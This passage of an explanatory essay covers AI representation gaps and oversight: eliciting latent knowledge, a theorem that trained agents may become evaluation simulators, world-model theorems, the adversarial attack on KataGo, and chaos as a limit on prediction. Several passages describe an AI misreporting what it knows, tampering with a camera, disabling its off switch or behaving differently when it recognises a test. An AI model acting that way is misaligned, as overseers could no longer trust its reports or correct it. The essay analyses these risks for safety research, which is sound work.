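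*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a stricter kind of translation as a linear function that converts one ontology's features into another's. For example, adding the number of cars to the number of lorries gives the exact number of vehicles, but no linear function gives that number from counts of only red and blue objects.

### Asking a system what it knows

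People face the reverse problem when a system has information they care about and they want it to report that information in terms they understand. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond by choosing complicated sequences of actions. It predicts what a camera will show after each sequence, and people approve the sequences that look good. Some look good only because they replace the diamond or tamper with the camera. The AI must in some sense know this, or it couldn't correctly predict what the camera will show.

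The obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do equally well:

- A *direct translator* converts the AI's model into human terms. If the AI tracks what is at every point in space, the reporter finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the vault.
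- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video.

They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and nobody can reliably label those cases for training. ARC, which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into a theorem. The paper represents the environment as a network of variables that cause one another. A variable is *latent* for the developers if they can't observe it directly, so their feedback can't depend on it directly either. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's real value, and *honest* if it gives the value that the agent's own model makes most probable. An agent is *robustly capable* over a set of situations if it behaves optimally in all of them.

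The theorem makes three main assumptions. The agent earns its reward by matching the evaluator's best guess. The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but would make some in other situations. And the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in training, which means that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. The strategy may therefore produce an *evaluation simulator*, which reports what the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest agent.

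For example, suppose an engineer correctly labels 1,000 pieces of code as sound or faulty. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator can both score 100%. If both are then given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot, the honest agent calls it faulty and the simulator calls it sound. The developers could not have told from the training scores which agent they had.

Evaluator mistakes during training make the problem worse. If the engineer always misses one recognisable type of bug that appears in 5% of the code, the honest agent scores 95%, while the simulator still scores 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions on the environment, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator when the evaluator makes mistakes the agent can learn to predict.

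The impossibility theorem is weaker than its title suggests, because it rules out only a guarantee of success. A method that produced an honest agent 99% of the time would be consistent with it. The theorem also depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, which developers can try to make false. They could use interpretability tools to reward an agent for what happens inside it as well as for its answers, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as future work. Or they could look for a training method that favours translation over simulation, perhaps because translation takes less computation. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of methods for favouring honest reporters, but for each one they could imagine a case in which it would fail.

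The theorem is also stronger than it looks. It assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and even then the agent may be dishonest. Without that assumption, it becomes unclear what honesty requires. If a question refers to a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model, the agent has no most probable value to report.

### Don't language models already know what people mean?

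Language models learn from human writing, so they may already have human concepts. There is some evidence for this. *Natural Latents* points out that neural networks seem to contain a great deal of interpretable structure. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* says that everyday concepts such as "dog" will probably stay much the same as systems improve, because there may be no better way to recognise dogs. It adds that alien concepts are far more likely in physics and mathematics, where people regularly replace their own concepts.

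A modern system can probably represent well-being, or a stolen diamond, but its objective may not use those concepts. A language model that can explain well-being perfectly will still learn to maximise clicks if its training rewards only clicks. The clearest example is the evaluation simulator in the theorem, which can correctly model both the code and the engineer, represent the code as faulty, and still call it sound because its goal favours that answer.

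Designers can use what a model has learned by describing a goal in words and having the model score the outcomes. This has an advantage over counting clicks, because the score can respond to attributes that nobody listed. But the optimiser is maximising the score, so a glass replica that the model classifies as a diamond will score as well as a real one. Neth cites experiments from 2023 in which optimising against a learned reward model produced the same pattern as the table above, with true value rising at first and then falling.

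To test whether a system reports what it knows or what its evaluator would believe, researchers need questions on which the two differ and whose answers they already know. For instance, they could plant bugs in code and train the system with feedback from an engineer who doesn't know about them. The system would fail the test if it called the bugs harmless. Reporting them would be some evidence of honesty, but only about questions that somebody can check.

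## Could a superhuman optimiser be beaten this way?

People who cannot check everything a very capable system knows might still hope to find something it cannot represent, and defeat it there. After all, a program of novice strength beat KataGo, which plays Go far better than any human. The general form of this hope has five premises:

1. *Limits*: any agent's representation is bounded.
2. *Gaps*: some problems therefore lie outside it.
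3. *Relevance*: some of those problems bear on the agent's aims.
4. *Discovery*: a weaker party can find such a problem and pose it.
5. *No repair*: the agent cannot fill the gap before it loses.

If all five are true of an agent, a weaker party can beat it, however good it is at everything else.

It is hard to deny that an optimiser has *limits* and *gaps*, because any agent is smaller than the world that contains it. But they are very weak evidence that it can be beaten. For example, no system can represent the position of every grain of sand on Mars, and nobody could defeat a system by exploiting that.

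Leaving out data can even improve a model's predictions. AI weather models learn from about forty years of past weather, in data too coarse to show small, fast movements of air. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this omission in Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at every tenth time step, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of a network trained on the full data. In the full system, tiny errors in the fast variables quickly spread to the slow ones, and the network trained on the full data reproduced this error growth.

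A similar pattern appears in Pangu-Weather, a family of real forecasting models. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for only 2.0. The one-hour version also has to run 24 times as often, so accumulated errors may explain part of the difference. In any case, a weaker party needs a gap in the optimiser's representation that changes which action is best, and many gaps don't.

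### What success at many goals requires

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent cannot succeed at a wide range of goals without learning how its environment works. They assume the environment has finitely many states and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

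A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as finding an engineer and then alerting her, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance.

The theorem states that anybody who can see which actions such an agent chooses for different goals can work out every transition probability P, with an error of at most

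√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose a lift button works 70% of the time. The agent can succeed by ringing a bell and then seeing the button work at most k times in ten presses, or by blowing a whistle and then seeing it work more than k times. It can't influence the button, so its only decision is which outcome to bet on. "More than k" is the better bet for every k up to 6, and "at most k" is better from 7 upwards. An agent that bets well switches from the whistle to the bell at k = 7, which reveals that the button works about 70% of the time.

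If δ is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0075 for goals of depth 10,001. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption, but the reconstructed probabilities were still accurate on average.

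This result counts against *relevance*. An agent that has mastered many long goals cannot be badly wrong about the events those goals depend on, so its blind spots shrink as it becomes more competent.

Relative to an event's true probability, the bound on the agent's error is largest for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101 can be wrong by up to 0.0047, nearly five times that probability, so it may treat the event as impossible. To bring the bound below 0.001, the agent would have to master goals with more than 2,200 sub-goals. Circular groups were also rare in KataGo's training.

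The theorem guarantees nothing outside the goals an agent has mastered. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version that requires good performance only on average, and stresses that no such theorem can guarantee that an agent makes a distinction its goals never test. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite bets already achieves at least half the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing about its world model.

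Cifuentes also covers agents that see the world only partly, but here the guarantee depends on whether the goals refer to the true state of the world or only to what the agent observes. Only the first kind of goal requires the agent to know how the true state changes. A diamond-guarding system whose goal is a good camera picture can therefore do its task perfectly without distinguishing the diamond from a glass replica.

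### Finding the gap

The Go attack is the best evidence for *discovery*, but it relied on unusually favourable conditions:

- *A frozen opponent.* KataGo's weights did not change in response to the attack, so a trick that worked once kept working.
- *Unlimited queries.* The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position.
- *Cheap repeated games.* A loss cost only computing time, and KataGo's developers had published early, weak versions to practise on.

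The attackers were weaker than KataGo at Go, but they still had substantial computing power. Training KataGo took more than 15,000 days on a V100 graphics processor, and the cyclic adversary needed 14% of that, or roughly 2,100 days. The earlier attack, which tricked KataGo into passing too soon, needed only about 20 days.

Suppose one plan in a thousand would defeat some system. An attacker with a copy of the system can try 3,000 plans in private and has a 95% chance of finding one that works. An attacker with no copy and only one attempt has a 0.1% chance.

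However, an attacker needs these conditions only to find a weakness, not to use it. Wang and colleagues report that their adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and a human expert learned the method from its games. If a company sells access to a model or publishes its weights, attackers can practise on it, and what they learn may work against a related system they have never seen. Discovering a weakness is therefore plausible for widely available systems, but much more doubtful for a system that only its developer can query.

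### Repairing it in time

KataGo does not learn during a game. Even if it could, it would usually have learned too late, because its estimate of its chances typically collapsed just one move before it lost the ring, when the group could no longer be saved. *No repair* is true whenever the first sign of a problem comes too late to fix it.

Some current systems do revise their models as they play. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes an agent that can write a program to simulate each ARC-AGI-3 game and rewrite the program when a prediction fails. Using Claude Opus 5, this agent got a perfect score on the 25 public games for $2,986. Less than four months later, it did the same with GPT-6.2 Sol for about $31. The frozen KataGo is a poor guide to how such a system would respond to a strange new position.

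But these games do not advance until the player moves. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an agent can edit and test its model for as long as it likes, because only its moves in the real game count. An opponent would use that time to act. The same paper suggests that agents sometimes commit to a wrong model too early.

Failed predictions also don't reveal everything that needs repair. In an earlier experiment with Claude Opus 4.8, Lehmann and colleagues compared two versions of an agent. One asked for a new model when it wanted one, and the other repaired the model automatically after every failed check. Automatic repair produced much more accurate simulations but a lower score, 83.07 against 88.49. Each version was run only once, so the difference could be chance, but they offer a reasonable explanation, which is that a simulation can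 predict every move correctly without identifying the goal. A trap that matches the agent's predictions until the last moment would not trigger a repair.

Repairing one gap may also leave others open, as it did when Tseng and colleagues retrained KataGo. Whether these remaining gaps matter depends on the stakes. KataGo could play again after losing a game, and a powerful AI system could likewise continue after losing a minor contest. The weaker party's first success would need to be decisive to stop such a system for good.

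The argument therefore depends mostly on *discovery* and *no repair*, which are hard to satisfy together. An attacker without a frozen copy has to probe the real system, and every failed attempt gives that system evidence about what the attacker is looking for. The Go attackers avoided this problem because their opponent could not learn from them.

### Storms and pinballs

Another argument for limits on superhuman systems relies on chaos, which makes some things unpredictable even to an agent that can represent them perfectly. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, uses a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius R, separated by gaps of length L. If two possible paths start a tiny distance apart, each bounce multiplies that distance by at least 2L/R, which is 5 when R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm.

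An uncertainty the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after twelve bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would add only about four bounces, and quantum mechanics rules out making the uncertainty far smaller than an atom.

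Nothing is missing from the player's representation here, since the rules are simple geometry and the player can describe every path the ball might take. Weather is similar. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the historical climate. A system could represent every feature of a storm and still be unable to forecast where it will be in three weeks.

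In a contest, chaos affects both sides. An agent that knows it cannot predict the thirteenth bounce can spread its probabilities widely and refuse to bet, and a weaker opponent cannot predict that bounce either. The memoryless agent in the coin example lost because its opponent could predict the next toss and it couldn't. Chaos limits how far ahead a superhuman planner can get, but doesn't by itself give an opponent a way to beat it.

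Heninger and Johnson think chaos offers some protection. If parts of human behaviour are chaotic, even a superintelligence could not always predict how a person would respond, which would make people harder to manipulate. The reply *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, since they would also imply that humans cannot plan. Planners can also avoid chaos or suppress it. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. Heninger makes a similar point about professional pinball players, who catch the ball on a flipper and aim for the ramps, where its path is predictable.

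A bad forecast does not by itself show which kind of limit caused it. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) cites evaluations in which AI models did badly on record-breaking weather and severe tropical cyclones, possibly because their training data contained few examples, which would be a learned blind spot. In the paper's own results for 178 cyclones, however, two AI models in operational use improved on a leading physics-based forecast, and by more near cyclones than globally. If training on more examples of severe storms improves forecasts at the same lead time, chaos was not what limited them.

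### Ignorance as protection

Some people conclude that gaps in an AI system's representation could make it safer, because a system that cannot represent its overseers cannot plan to deceive them. A program that designs bridges, for example, can do its job without any model of the people who might switch it off.

The contrapositive of Richens and colleagues' theorem supports this idea. An agent whose choices do not reflect how some part of the world works must do badly at some multi-step goals involving that part. So a system with no usable model of its off switch could not be good at the full range of long plans for disabling the switch, though it might still disable it by accident.

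Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal without such a model if it only pursues goals that it must reach on its next step. No one could recover even rough transition probabilities from its choices. Designers might therefore build useful systems that choose each step well but have no model for planning further ahead.

Beating an optimiser this way is difficult because an agent may model things its task doesn't require. A language model's training text mentions off switches whether or not its task involves them. Leaving dangerous tasks out of training may not help either, because the proof requires only a small set of simple goals. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent could learn enough from simple tasks to succeed, in principle, at any other task in the same environment. A system that builds new models as it goes, like the one that plays ARC-AGI-3, could also fill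 a gap its designers left on purpose.

Deliberate narrowness is therefore most promising for tools with narrow jobs. It offers much less protection against general agents, because succeeding at many long goals requires a broad model. Designers could instead restrict what an agent believes, for example by making it always expect to be caught, but the agent may still misbehave if it stands to gain more than they foresaw.

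### Destroying what the agent does not represent

Others see the same gaps as a cause of accidents. A robot that trims hedges and has no category for nests will destroy nests, even though it wasn't designed to harm birds. A more powerful system with a similar gap could do far more damage. If the thing it leaves out competes with its objective for resources, harder optimisation will tend to push that thing to its minimum.

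This argument needs fewer assumptions than the argument that a weaker party could win. No one has to find or exploit the gap in the agent's representation. The gap only has to concern something people care about, even if it doesn't affect the agent's own aims. The agent is also less likely to repair such a gap, since a robot that destroys a nest can still trim the hedge perfectly, and its results give it no reason to look for a missing category. The world-model theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot can recognise a nest, because none of its goals require it to.

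The best reply is that a language model controlling the hedge trimmer would have a concept of nests, and would probably detect some harms that people would miss. This makes accidents from missing concepts less likely as systems improve, although a system's objective may still leave out things the system can represent. The reply also gives little reassurance about things that no one has described.

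To reconcile the two conclusions, designers would have to keep a system ignorant of its off switch while teaching it about everything it might harm, including its overseers. This is difficult because a system needs a good model of people to avoid hurting them, and it could use much of the same knowledge to mislead them. For a general agent, ignorance seems the worse choice because it makes accidents more likely, and the agent may learn what was withheld anyway.

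### What the overseers leave out

Human overseers also have bounded representations, and so do the tests they write. OpenAI looked into the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the test software caused much of the problem. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol solved all six levels when it used software that let it carry more information over between moves. An overseer who relied on the official result would have concluded that the model lacked an ability it had.

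GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer moves than people in the games it could solve. ARC Prize, which designed the benchmark, had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people, even in games they could solve.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that these limits are partly unavoidable. An agent is general only relative to some distribution of tasks, and a small change in that distribution can give the agent tasks it fails at. The paper also uses Rice's theorem, a classic result about computer programs, to argue that no procedure can correctly decide for every possible agent whether it is general.

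Both points need qualifying. If scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can change the average score by at most 0.01. Slightly altering every task is more dangerous, since a single extra stone can close a ring on a Go board. A procedure that cannot judge every agent may still judge many of them correctly, especially if it can return "don't know".

In practice, the choice of test cases matters more. If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its overseers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one such task in a thousand. That confidence applies only to tasks from the same source. If nobody thought to include a hedge with a nest in it, another 3,000 tests from that source would not show how the system handles one.

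Overseers do have one advantage over an outside attacker. Before releasing a system, its developer can query a frozen copy without limit and lose only computing time when an attack fails, as the Go attackers could. An adversary trained under these conditions can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for, as the Go adversary did with circular groups. This works less well if the system can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The adversary also needs a way to tell when it has succeeded. Go provides a final score, but no score will measure damage to something that the score's designers never considered.
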